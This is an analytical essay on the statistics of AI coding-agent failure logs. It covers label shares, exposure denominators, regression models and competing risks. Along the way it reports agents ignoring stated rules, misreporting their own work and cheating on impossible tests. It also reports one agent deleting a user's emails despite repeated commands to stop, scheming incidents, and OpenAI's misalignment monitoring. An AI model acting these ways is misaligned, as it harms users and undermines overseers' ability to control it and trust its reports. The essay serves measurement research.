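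Other groups have started counting cells routinely. For *Quantitative microbiome profiling links gut community variation to microbial load* (2017), Vandeputte, Kathagen and colleagues counted the cells in stool samples as well as sequencing them. In *Count your blessings*, a post about the method, the team reports that cell density differed up to tenfold between healthy people and up to fiftyfold when patients were included. The share of *Bacteroides* bacteria had seemed higher in people with Crohn's disease, a bowel condition. *Methods in Nutrition & Gut Microbiome Research*, which summarises a later talk by Vandeputte, attributes this apparent rise to a fall in the total number of bacteria.

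Measuring the total also works better than purely statistical corrections. *Benchmarking microbiome transformations favors experimental quantitative approaches* (Lloréns-Rico, Vieira-Silva and colleagues, 2021) compared thirteen ways of analysing simulated gut communities of varying size. The approaches that used a measurement of the total outperformed the others.

A third option is to add a stable category. In *A mathematical framework to correct for compositionality in microbiome data sets*, Forry, Servetas and colleagues (2026) add a known amount of reference material to each sample and scale everything else to it. The nearest equivalent for a failure log would be a category whose rate is known from another source, such as failures caused by an outside service that publishes a record of its outages.

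### Complications in real failure logs

The textbook methods assume that each failure belongs to one category. In Tang and colleagues' data, 30% of episodes carry two or more symptom labels, and the percentages add to about 131%. Closure is weaker here, because two categories can both gain share without any other category losing it. If a labeler became more willing to add a second label, several percentages would rise at once, even if the agents behaved as before.

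The overlap affects the categories that attract the most attention. Constraint violations appear in 38% of the episodes and inaccurate self-reporting in 23%. But 28% of the episodes with inaccurate self-reporting also involve a violation, for example when an agent claims to have met a condition it ignored. About 6% of all episodes count towards both categories, so together the two cover about 55% of episodes instead of 61%. If the overlap has grown, part of the rise in the two percentages comes from counting the same episodes twice.

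Treating each combination of labels as its own category makes the shares sum to 100%. Calculating each category's share of all labels does too, and would put constraint violations at 29%. It also helps to report the average number of labels per episode (1.31 in this dataset) for each period, because a change in it would show that labelling habits had changed.

Rare categories cause another problem, because their counts can be zero and the logarithm of zero doesn't exist. Malformed commands and tool calls appear in 2.9% of the episodes, so a day with 13 episodes has a 68% chance of having none. Analysts usually replace a zero with a small number, and Greenacre and Erb used half of the smallest possible value in their comparisons. The choice of number matters a great deal when counts are small. If a day has five violations and no malformed commands, replacing the zero with 0.5 gives a ratio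 of 10, and replacing it with 0.1 gives a ratio of 50.

Small daily totals also make the shares unreliable. Tang and colleagues limited their trends to months with more than 400 episodes, but a month just above that cutoff averages only about 13 a day. If 38% of failures are constraint violations, a daily share based on 13 episodes has a standard error of about 13 percentage points from chance alone. With 100 episodes, it would be about 5 points.

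Even that is too optimistic, because failures cluster within repositories. When two consecutive sessions in the same code repository failed, every type of symptom tended to recur. If malformed commands appeared in the first session, they were 4.1 times as likely as usual to appear in the second. Faulty code was 1.6 times as likely. An agent that uses the wrong syntax for a developer's command line may well do so again the next day.

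### Fitting a trend

Tang and colleagues estimated their trends by fitting straight lines to the daily shares. This method works even when some shares are zero, and its results are easy to read as percentage points gained or lost per day. If the categories don't overlap, the fitted shares also add up to 100%, as Greenacre and Erb prove for any set of shares fitted to the same explanatory variables.

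But a straight line fitted to shares can fall below zero. In Greenacre and Erb's analysis of the time-use survey, 490 of the 13,720 fitted values were slightly negative. Unless the analyst weights the days, a standard straight-line fit also gives a day with three failures as much influence as a day with a hundred.

Shares don't generally follow straight lines either. Suppose the trends in the example continue, so that each year violations fall to 0.6 of their previous rate, misread requests to 0.5 and faulty code to 0.24. The share of misread requests would go from 20% to 25%, 27%, 26% and then 24%. It rises while faulty code accounts for the largest part of the decline in failures, and falls once violations make up most of the remaining failures. The rate of misread requests halves every year, so neither the rise nor the fall reflects a change in how quickly agents are improving at reading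 requests.

Poisson regression deals with most of these problems by modelling the counts:

ln(expected count) = ln(exposure) + a + b × time.

The analyst fits this equation separately for each category. The rate changes by a factor of e^b per unit of time, so it can keep falling without becoming negative. The analyst doesn't have to replace zeros, and days with more use automatically get more weight. An episode with two labels counts once in each category's equation, so overlapping labels aren't a problem.

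For constraint violations in the example, b is ln(0.6) = −0.51 per year, and for faulty code it is ln(0.24) = −1.43. The difference between them, 0.92, equals the change in the additive log-ratio. A regression on shares can estimate only this difference.

*On the "Poisson Trick" and its Extensions for Fitting Multinomial Regression Models* (2017) shows that a multinomial regression, which models how the failures divide among the categories, gives the same estimates as a Poisson regression with a separate free parameter for each day's total. Those free parameters absorb any rise or fall in the overall failure rate. Replacing them with the known exposure lets the Poisson regression estimate the rates as well as the differences between them.

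Ordinary Poisson regression still understates the uncertainty when failures cluster, because it assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. Negative binomial regression allows a larger variance, often written as μ + αμ², where μ is the expected count and α measures the extra variation. With an expected count of 13 and α = 0.2, the standard deviation is 6.8 instead of 3.6. This model accounts for unusually bad days, but not for one repository failing in the same way week after week. To account for repeated failures like these, the analyst has to give each repository its own baseline rate or resample whole repositories.

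A negative binomial model fitted to each category, with turn counts as the exposure, that accounts for differences between repositories would be a better default than straight lines through daily shares. The lines are adequate to show which categories gained share, especially when the trends are large. Tang and colleagues' data already include the turn counts the model requires.

### A similar dispute about incoherent errors

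The same difficulty arose in a debate about how advanced AI might fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models tend to fail by consistently aiming at the wrong outcome or by behaving inconsistently. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average:

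error = bias² + variance.

Their main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by error, so it is a share. If bias² falls from 80 to 10 while variance falls from 20 to 10, error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, although the model has become less erratic. Similarly, when the team trained small models to imitate a step-by-step optimisation procedure, bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased, so variance made up more of the remaining error. In tests of Qwen3, a family of language models, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though that rise was noisy.

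RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfect but score as almost completely incoherent. RobertM also thought the word "incoherence" invited readers to imagine an agent too disorganised to be dangerous. The abstract of the "Hot Mess" paper's conference version had used plain "incoherence" for the measure.

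In replies to the post, the researchers accepted that the term had caused confusion and that parts of their blog post were overstated. In the revised blog post, they explain that they care mainly about what errors look like, "rather than how frequently they occur". One researcher also defended the measure, arguing that the question was what a failure will look like when a powerful but imperfect model fails.

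That is a fair use of a share, much like a developer asking what probably went wrong in a run that has just failed. But the paper's abstract goes further and suggests that future AIs will be "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal". That is a claim about frequency, so it depends on the size of the bias, which error-incoherence alone can't show. The paper's separate curves for bias and variance are better evidence for it.

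The paper's results on reasoning length are less exposed to this problem. For each question, the researchers compared attempts in which a model reasoned for longer than usual with attempts in which it reasoned for less. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer attempts, while accuracy was about the same. If accuracy is a reasonable guide to total error, the variance itself must have been higher. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this may be a property of the questions, since a long chain of reasoning can make more wrong answers seem plausible than a short one can. The extra variance would still be real under that explanation.

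## Choosing the denominator: turns, sessions and opportunities

The choice of denominator can decide which of two agents looks worse, and whether an agent seems to be improving. Most of the rates so far have been per turn, but in one turn an agent might give a one-line answer or spend 40 minutes editing and testing. As people hand over more work with each message, each turn counted in the rate covers more work.

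In the made-up example, constraint violations fell from 45 to 27 per 1,000 turns. Suppose the average turn also grew from 8 tool calls to 16. Violations then fell from 5.6 to 1.7 per 1,000 tool calls, a drop of 70% instead of 40%. The common units are linked by multiplication:

failures per session = failures per tool call × tool calls per turn × turns per session.

The Copilot sample averaged about 8 tool calls per turn and 7 turns per session. If either average changes, at least one of the failure rates has to change too, even if the agent makes the same number of mistakes per action.

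| Exposure | What the rate is good for | What it hides when turns grow longer |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | How often a request goes wrong | Each request covers more work |
| Session | How often a sitting goes wrong | More work per turn, and any change in the number of turns |
| Tool call | Errors in single actions | Whether the extra calls were necessary |
| Hour of autonomous work | How often unattended work goes wrong | How much the agent gets done in an hour |
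| Task | Failures per piece of work | Growth in the size of the tasks people delegate |
| User | The burden on one person | Growth in how much each person uses the agent |
| Opportunity | How reliably the agent keeps a rule that applies | How long it had to keep the rule within each turn |

Each of these denominators can skew the failure rate. An agent that reads the same file five times makes more tool calls, which lowers its failure rate per call. A faster model does more in an hour, so its hourly failure rate can rise even as its work gets more reliable. Session counts depend on users' habits, since one developer may keep a conversation open all day while another starts a new one for every request. Tasks are closest to what people care about, but logs rarely mark where a task begins and ends, so someone has to decide.

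### A reversal in the coding-agent sessions

In Tang and colleagues' data, constraint violations made up a larger share of failures at the command line than in code editors. They were less frequent per turn at the command line, but more frequent per session.

The study doesn't give the number of failure episodes in each setting, but its percentages imply it. Constraint violations appear in 49.49% of command-line episodes, 32.26% of editor episodes and 38.33% of all episodes. If p is the fraction of episodes that come from the command line, then

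38.33 = 49.49p + 32.26(1 − p), so p = 6.07 ÷ 17.23 ≈ 0.35.

The other six categories also give about 35%, which puts roughly 5,680 of the 16,118 episodes at the command line and 10,440 in editors. Dividing by the number of sessions gives the rates per session, and multiplying the published failure rates per turn by the shares gives the rates per turn.

| | Command line | Editor |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 8,343 | 12,231 |
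| Episodes (estimated) | 5,680 | 10,440 |
| Episodes per session | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Share with a constraint violation | 49% | 32% |
| Violations per session | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Episodes per turn | 0.051 | 0.132 |
| Violations per turn | 0.025 | 0.043 |

Command-line sessions had about 22% more violations per session than editor sessions, but 41% fewer per turn. Both results are correct because command-line sessions have more turns. The estimates imply an average of about 13 turns per command-line session and 6.5 per editor session.

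The calculation is approximate. The study's description of its two data sources implies a split that differs from this one by 30 sessions, which is too few to matter. The study also doesn't report how it averaged the rates per turn, which could matter a lot. Suppose one session has one turn and one failure, and another has 99 turns and one failure. Pooling the turns gives 2 failures in 100 turns, or 0.02 per turn, but averaging the two sessions' rates gives about 0.505.

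Pooling seems more likely. The median session had 5 turns at the command line and 3 in editors, and the 95th percentiles were 59 and 25 turns. If session lengths follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for skewed data, the averages would be about 15 turns at the command line and 7 in editors, close to the 13 and 6.5 that pooled rates imply.

Whether the order reverses depends on the category. Here is the command-line rate divided by the editor rate for several kinds of failure.

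| | Per turn | Per session |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Faulty code | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 0.51 | 1.04 |
| Constraint violations | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| Malformed commands and tool calls | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| Damage outside the project | 1.6 | 3.3 |

Command-line sessions have about 2.06 times as many turns as editor sessions, so a failure that is less common per turn at the command line is more common per session if its rate per turn there is between 0.49 and 1 times the editor rate. Faulty code is less common at the command line on both measures. Damage to systems outside the project, such as a company's cloud servers, is more common there on both. The percentages imply only about 34 such episodes at the command line and 15 in editors, so the difference per turn could be due to chance, but the larger difference per session probably isn't.

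Which group does worse on constraint violations depends on the denominator. Someone who wants to know how likely the next message is to end in a broken rule should use the rate per turn. A manager who expects each developer to run ten sessions a week should use the rate per session. Neither comparison shows that the command line itself causes or prevents violations, because the two groups also use different agents for different work.

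The same arithmetic can reverse a trend. If a log went from all editor sessions to all command-line sessions like these, violations would fall by 41% per turn and rise by 22% per session, even if the agents in each group behaved as before.

### Turns are getting longer

The longest turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have become much longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions and found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length, the time the agent works without stopping, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. Only one turn in a thousand lasts that long, so this is weak evidence about typical turns. But if an agent breaks rules at a constant rate per minute, a 45-minute turn has on average 1.8 times as many violations as a 25-minute one.

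The increase was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only reason and that existing models could already work more independently than people let them. If so, exposure per turn can grow because users change their habits, even if the model stays the same.

Permission settings also affect violation counts, because a permission prompt lets the user block a forbidden command before it runs. With automatic approval, the same attempt becomes a completed violation. Newer users let Claude Code act without asking permission in roughly 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often. Completed violations per turn could therefore rise even if the agent attempts no more of them.

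Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Anthropic reports that success on the hardest tasks doubled. If every session consisted of an opening request plus one turn for each intervention, the average session would have shrunk from 6.4 turns to 4.3. If the agent also committed 0.3 violations per session throughout, violations per 1,000 turns would have risen 49%, from 47 to 70, during a period when staff got more done with less supervision.

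Tang and colleagues found the opposite trend: the failure rate per turn fell. If turns also grew longer in their data, the failure rate per unit of work fell even faster. That would be encouraging, but the inference assumes that users noticed and complained about failures in long turns as readily as in short ones.

Longer turns also make the logs harder to read. Tang and colleagues kept every user message in full but cut the middle out of long agent turns before a language model looked for failures. When they repeated the extraction on 30 sessions without the cuts, the two sets of episodes overlapped by 82%. This suggests the cuts did limited harm overall, but the 30 sessions can't show whether the harm grew as turns lengthened.

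A later study by Anthropic, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If the hourly rate of violations stays constant, someone who goes from 5 hours a week to 20 would meet four times as many. The number of failures per user therefore measures the burden on that person but doesn't show whether the agent got worse.

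### Counting the chances to break a rule

An agent can't violate a constraint that nobody has stated, so the most direct measure of how well it follows rules is violations per opportunity, where an opportunity is a turn in which a stated rule applied. Epidemiologists similarly calculate the rate of prostate cancer among men instead of the whole population.

The adjustment can reverse a trend. In the running example, suppose a rule applied in 30% of turns in the first period and 15% in the second, perhaps because developers had started to trust the agent and wrote fewer instructions.

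| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per 1,000 turns | 45 | 27 |
| Turns with an applicable rule, per 1,000 | 300 | 150 |
| Violations per opportunity | 15% | 18% |

Violations per turn fell by 40%, but the agent became slightly worse at following rules when a rule applied. Developers could equally have written more rules. If a rule had applied in 60% of turns in the second period, the violation rate per opportunity would have fallen from 15% to 4.5%.

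The comparison between command-line and editor sessions also depends on opportunities. Violations per turn at the command line were 0.59 times the editor rate, so command-line agents would be worse per opportunity only if the share of turns where a stated rule applied was less than 59% of the share in editors. That seems unlikely, because Tang and colleagues attribute 11% of command-line failures to vague or incomplete instructions, against 18% in editors, which may mean that developers spell out more of what they want at the command line. But these percentages are also shares of failures, so they are weak evidence about how often rules applied.

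Researchers also have to decide what counts as one opportunity. Some rules in Tang and colleagues' data concern a single request, such as one for a small database change that the agent expanded into a full migration. Others apply for the whole session, such as an instruction to mark tasks as done only after the developer approves. A session with five standing rules and ten turns could count as ten opportunities, if each turn is one, or as fifty, if each rule counts separately on each turn.

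People may add rules as they learn what goes wrong, which can raise the share of turns with a violation even if the agent is no less reliable. An agent that follows each rule 98% of the time, independently of the others, breaks at least one rule in 2% of turns when it has one rule and in about 18% when it has ten. Counting each rule in each turn as a separate opportunity therefore measures reliability better than counting turns, though counting turns is closer to what the developer experiences.

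The opportunity to count is different for other types of failure. For a malformed command, it is a tool call. For inaccurate self-reporting, it is a statement the agent makes about its own work, so an agent that writes long progress reports has more chances to get something wrong. For damage outside the project, it is an action that could affect an outside system, and many editor sessions may have no such actions.

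Counting opportunities takes more work than counting turns, but a sample would often be enough. If researchers read 500 random turns and find an applicable rule in 30% of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 34%. With 45 violations per 1,000 turns, the rate per opportunity would then be between about 13% and 17%, ignoring any uncertainty in the violation count. Researchers would need a new sample for each period, since the share of turns with an applicable rule can change. They should also look for rules outside the conversation, because developers often keep standing instructions in a separate file that a transcript may not show.

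### Counts without usage data

Public reports of AI misbehaviour usually come without a denominator, such as the number of sessions in which it could have occurred. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, searched posts on X for screenshots and shared conversations that showed AI systems deceiving people or acting against their wishes. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the results for 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The paper defines "scheming" as covertly pursuing goals that people did not intend, but it also counts related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

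The search returned about 3.4 million posts. A language model picked out 183,420 that might describe such behaviour, and a stronger model scored the evidence in each one from 0 to 9. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

The monthly count of incidents grew by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. To check whether people were simply talking more about AI, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with two other counts. Posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of 1.7, and posts that combined a mention of AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3. Incidents therefore grew much faster than discussion of AI.

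The comparison is useful, but posts measure how much people talk about AI, while the risk of an incident depends on how much they use it and what they let it do. Someone who complains about chatbots every day can raise the number of posts without ever running an agent, and an engineer who starts leaving agents to work overnight adds a lot of exposure but may never post about it.

The number of incidents in such a collection is a product of four quantities:

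incidents found = sessions × incidents per session × chance that someone posts evidence × chance that the search finds it.

The growth factors multiply in the same way. If the number of agent sessions tripled and users became 1.7 times as likely to post evidence, the count would rise 5.1 times with no change in the agents' behaviour. An observed rise of 4.9 times would then mean slightly fewer incidents per session. If sessions grew only 1.5 times and users became 1.3 times as likely to post, incidents per session would have risen about 2.5 times, and the counts from X are consistent with either case.

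Agent use grew quickly around this time. According to Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also list releases during their study, including OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, and several models built for longer independent work. Neither comparison count adjusts for this growth, because agent use might rise sharply but add only a little to the general discussion of AI.

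The scoring adds another uncertainty. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received a 5, the lowest qualifying score. A post could score 4 because its evidence was incomplete, so more posts would qualify if users learned to share fuller screenshots.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that their method cannot "reliably track changes in propensity over time", and that the increase could come from wider deployment, heavier use or changes in reporting. To estimate a model's tendency to scheme, they would need the opportunity count, meaning how many interactions there were in which it "could have schemed but did not". They still argue that the data can indicate whether such behaviour is becoming more or less common. That seems reasonable for a spike over a few days, when use and posting habits have little time to change, but much less so for a trend over five months.

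The collection is more convincing as evidence that certain failures happen at all. In one case, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while ignoring repeated commands to stop. We can learn from that case without a denominator. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their project with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Such reports can reveal a side effect that trials missed, but estimating how often it occurs also requires knowing how many people took the drug.

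Later counts from the Centre's Loss of Control Observatory made headlines in August 2026. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far that year. Although the count nearly doubled from June to July, July's 9.9 incidents a day was about the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study. If the 1,664 incidents run to the end of July, January to May averaged 240 a month, so June's count was unusually low.

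InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports that the Centre considered the latest two months a record. June's 158 doesn't fit that, so the Observatory may have changed its method since the original study, or the two months may have been July and August. The article also repeats the Observatory's warning that its numbers depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems publicly.

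Other incident collections have the same weakness, but it comes from editors' choices rather than users' posts. The AI Incident Database (2026) explains in a roundup that clusters in its records partly reflect what its editors researched and processed at the time. For example, reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo prompted an editor to look for earlier cases there, so the resulting cluster doesn't show that such harms are especially common in Kosovo.

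Even the number of incidents can depend on how they are grouped. The OECD runs a monitor that groups news articles about AI harms. Its entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* covers the whole July increase, so what one collection records as more than 300 incidents is a single entry in another.

### A log with a known total

OpenAI monitors its staff's use of coding agents, so it knows how many runs it has checked. IT Brief UK reports that the monitoring system examined tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps in one run) in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, and none from real use reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

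The number of alerts is similar to the Centre's 698 incidents, and both projects covered five months, but OpenAI's count can be turned into a rate. If "tens of millions" means 20 to 90 million trajectories, there were 11 to 50 moderate alerts per million, or at most about one in 20,000. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff provoking bad behaviour to test the system, so the rate in ordinary work was lower.

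The absence of top-level alerts is informative for the same reason. When an event never occurs in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. For 20 million trajectories, that limit is about one in 6.7 million. We would learn almost nothing from finding no such case on X, because we wouldn't know how many runs the posters had watched.

The limit applies only to cases the monitor would recognise. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others that they hadn't reported. This is a good sign, but employees are most likely to report misbehaviour that is easy to see, so the comparison can't show how many well-hidden cases both missed.

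These rates can't be compared directly with Tang and colleagues' 0.68 failure episodes per command-line session. Their episodes are mostly ordinary mistakes that annoyed a developer, while OpenAI's alerts concern suspected misalignment serious enough for staff to review. OpenAI's agents also work inside one company, whose staff may use them differently from the public.

A trajectory has the same weakness as a turn, because it can grow longer. If agents took twice as many steps per run, the rate of moderate alerts per million trajectories could double while the rate per million steps stayed constant. OpenAI's monitor already covers every tool call in the runs it checks, so the company could publish both rates each month.

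## How fixing one kind of failure exposes another

Runs can also get longer because the agent stops crashing. An agent that crashes on its third step has no later steps in which to break a rule, so fixing the crash gives it more chances to break one. Violations per run can then rise even if the agent is no more likely to break a rule at any given step.

Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) defines a competing risk as an event that prevents the event of interest from happening. For example, a patient who dies of cancer can't later die of heart disease. Similarly, a run that crashes can't go on to delete a file the user wanted to keep.

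### A worked example

Suppose an agent works in runs of up to 50 tool calls. Each call has a 0.2% chance of violating a constraint, which doesn't end the run, and a 5% chance of crashing, which does. The developers then cut the crash chance to 1% and change nothing else.

If c is the crash chance, a run reaches step t with probability (1 − c)^(t−1). Adding up these probabilities over 50 steps gives

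expected steps = [1 − (1 − c)^50] ÷ c.

The average run therefore lasts 18.5 steps before the fix and 39.5 after it. Multiplying these lengths by 0.002 gives the violations per run, and multiplying them by c gives the crashes per run.

| Per 1,000 runs | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 18,500 | 39,500 |
| Crashes | 923 | 395 |
| Violations | 37 | 79 |
| All failures | 960 | 474 |
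| Violations' share of failures | 3.8% | 16.7% |
| Violations per 1,000 steps | 2 | 2 |

In the earlier example, the violations' share rose even though their rate fell by 40%, only because other failures fell by a larger proportion. Here violations per run more than double, so people who start as many runs as before encounter more violations, though far fewer crashes. The fix prevents 528 crashes per 1,000 runs and adds 42 violations, so it reduces total harm unless a violation is more than about 12.5 times as bad as a crash.

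The fall in crashes still accounts for part of the rise in violations' share of failures. If violations had stayed at 37 per 1,000 runs, their share would still have risen to 8.5%. The additional violations raised it to 16.7%.

The share does not depend on how long the runs are, because the number of steps cancels out. It is 0.2/(0.2 + 5) before the fix and 0.2/(0.2 + 1) after it. The number of violations per run does vary with run length, and a better agent might finish its work sooner. If it needed at most 20 steps after the fix, it would commit 36 violations per 1,000 runs, slightly fewer than before, but violations would still make up 16.7% of the failures.

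### Hazard and cumulative incidence

Medical statisticians use two measures for competing risks. One, the cause-specific hazard, is the rate at which an event happens at a given moment among those who have had no event so far. In the example, the hazard of a violation is 0.2% per step both before and after the fix.

The cumulative incidence is the chance that the event happens by a given time and before any competing event. For this measure, only the first failure in each run counts. If v is the chance of a violation per step and c the chance of a crash, and at most one of them happens on a step, then

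cumulative incidence = v/(v + c) × [1 − (1 − v − c)^50].

The chance that a run's first failure is a violation therefore rises from 3.6% to 7.6%. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) uses the same formula for agents that act outside their permitted scope. With no limit on the number of steps, the term in brackets becomes 1 and the incidence becomes v/(v + c), which is also the violations' share of failures. In this simple model, the share is therefore the chance that a run's first failure would be a violation if the run continued until it failed.

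Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, recommend the hazard for studying causes and the cumulative incidence for predicting what will happen to patients. Similarly, for an AI agent, the hazard is the better measure of its disposition to break rules, while the cumulative incidence is the better measure of the risk to someone about to start a run.

Koller and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary drug trial. On placebo, patients die of the disease under study at a rate of 1 per unit of time and of other causes at a rate of 0.5, so a third of them eventually die of other causes. One treatment halves the death rate from the disease and leaves the rate from other causes unchanged, yet half of the patients who receive it eventually die of other causes.

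A second treatment cuts the death rate from the disease by 40% and from other causes by 20%, yet the proportion of patients who eventually die of other causes rises from 33% to 40%. The same could happen with an agent that gets better at everything. In the worked example, the chance of a violation per step would have to fall by 53% to keep violations per run from rising. If it fell by a third, the agent would follow rules more reliably at every step, but violations would still rise from 37 to 53 per 1,000 runs.

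The effect also works in reverse, as Austin and colleagues found among patients hospitalised with heart failure in Ontario. Cancer patients had a lower incidence of cardiac death (a ratio of 0.82 on an incidence-based measure). But among patients still alive, the rate of cardiac death was about the same with or without cancer (a ratio of 0.96). Some cancer patients died of something else first. Similarly, an agent that crashes in most of its runs can look well behaved because it has little time to break rules.

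A common mistake is to treat a competing event as if the researchers had lost track of the patient. In the heart failure data, this mistake raised the estimated five-year incidence of cardiovascular death from 36.8% to 43.0%. In the worked example, it would give a 9.5% chance of a violation within 50 steps both before and after the fix. That is the chance if no runs crashed, and it is correct only if the crashed runs would otherwise have continued like the rest.

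### What the crashed runs would have done

*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proved that data on first failures cannot test that assumption. Suppose each animal in an experiment has a potential age at death for each disease, meaning the age at which it would die if that disease were the only risk. We see only the lowest of these ages. The risks are independent if knowing one potential age would not help us predict the others.

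Tsiatis showed that for any pattern of first failures, some set of independent risks would produce exactly the same pattern. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit the data perfectly even when the risks are strongly related, so a good fit is not evidence of independence. In one of Tsiatis's examples, 37% of animals would survive to age 10 (in arbitrary units) if the first disease were the only risk, but the usual calculation, which assumes independence, gives 14%.

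For an agent, the missing information is what it would have done after the crash. The fix in the worked example adds 21 steps to the average run, and the earlier log contains no data on them. Crashes might be more common on difficult tasks, where the agent also breaks more rules, or on tasks that involve few rules at all. The old log would look the same in each of these cases:

| Chance of a violation in each added step | Violations per 1,000 runs after the fix | Violations per 1,000 steps after the fix |
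|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37 | 0.9 |
| 0.2% | 79 | 2.0 |
| 0.6% | 163 | 4.1 |

In the last row, the average chance of a violation per step doubles because the agent reaches more of the situations in which it tends to break rules. It would still behave the same way in any given situation, so even a rise in the rate per step doesn't prove that the agent's disposition has changed.

The steps that did happen are still useful. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* explains that researchers can estimate the hazard of one event even when a competing event ends the follow-up, but that the estimate doesn't show what would happen without the competing event. *Understanding competing risks* also recommends working with hazards instead of potential failure times, which nobody can observe.

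More data about each case can sometimes overcome Tsiatis's limit. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) shows that this can work when the recorded characteristics affect the timing of failures in one of two specified ways. For an agent, these characteristics might include the difficulty of the task.

Unlike doctors, researchers who study agents can also repair the cause of a crash, restart the run from a saved copy and see what the agent does next. Many violations don't end the run, so a log of every failure contains more information than the data in Tsiatis's problem, which record only the first failure, though the log still ends at the crash.

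### Safety failures in correct work

Some runs that no longer crash finish the task but break a rule along the way. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistants on 100 everyday tasks and graded correctness and safety separately. In one task, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose a time for a clinic appointment, but the agent fails on safety if it reveals the entry in its reply.

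The main comparison covers 53,100 runs of 12 models in five harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and takes action). The table divides the runs by whether the agent met every correctness requirement.

| | Runs | Runs with a safety failure | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met every correctness requirement | 26,151 | 2,589 | 9.9% |
| Did not | 26,949 | 5,751 | 21.3% |
| All | 53,100 | 8,340 | 15.7% |

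A taxonomy that codes only failed tasks, as MAST does, would miss the 2,589 safety failures in the first row, or 31% of the total. Koc and colleagues' wider results are similar. They cover 19 models and 84,600 runs, and 4,560 of the 40,871 correct runs (11.2%) had a safety failure.

More capable models have a larger share of their safety failures in correct runs. The published percentages imply that correct runs contain about 8% of safety failures for GPT-6 Luna, which has the lowest pass rate, and 46% for GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest. Luna's safety failure rate is 2.2 times Astra's across all runs, but 3.8 times Astra's if we count only the failures in incorrect runs. A taxonomy limited to incorrect runs would therefore exaggerate how much safer the stronger model is, and could hide a rise in rule-breaking as agents improve.

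Some of these failures differ from the violations in the worked example. One ShellBench task requires a plan that covers a child's school pickup, and 422 of 531 answers failed that requirement. An answer that doesn't mention the pickup also fails, so a run that crashes without producing anything adds a safety failure instead of preventing one. Meta's Muse Wonder Full failed on safety in 26.0% of its runs in the Claude Code harness, but in 18.9% of those runs it failed every requirement, which Koc and colleagues treat as a sign that it left no answer. Fixing crashes would lower this kind of safety failure, so the direction of the effect depends on whether a rule forbids an action or requires one.

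The grading is also imperfect. A language model graded 90 of the tasks. Human annotators agreed with 81 of the 84 safety passes they checked but only 10 of the 17 safety failures. Passes are far more common than failures, so the wrong passes and wrong failures might roughly cancel out, but the sample is too small to be sure.

An agent can complete a task correctly and still cause a safety failure without intending to break a rule. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) point out that agents can expose sensitive data in routine work because they don't understand how sensitive the data is or who will see it.

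### Breaking a rule to finish the task

So far, the worked example assumes that the fix leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. But a more capable agent may avoid a crash by breaking a rule. For example, an earlier agent that lacked permission to open a file would have stopped with an error, while a more capable one might give every user full access to the folder.

Suppose the agent avoids one in twenty of the eliminated crashes by breaking a rule. The chance of a crash falls by 4 percentage points per step, so the chance of a violation rises by 0.2 points, from 0.2% to 0.4%. The agent then commits 158 violations per 1,000 runs instead of 79, and violations make up 29% of failures instead of 17%. The additional steps multiply the violations per run by 2.1, and the change in behaviour doubles them again.

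There is some evidence that agents break rules more often when they can't finish a task otherwise. Bouke describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Giving agents the option to flag a task for a human cut cheating from 54% to 9%. Stopping to ask for help is therefore a competing event too, and training an agent to give up less often could increase violations in the same way as fixing crashes.

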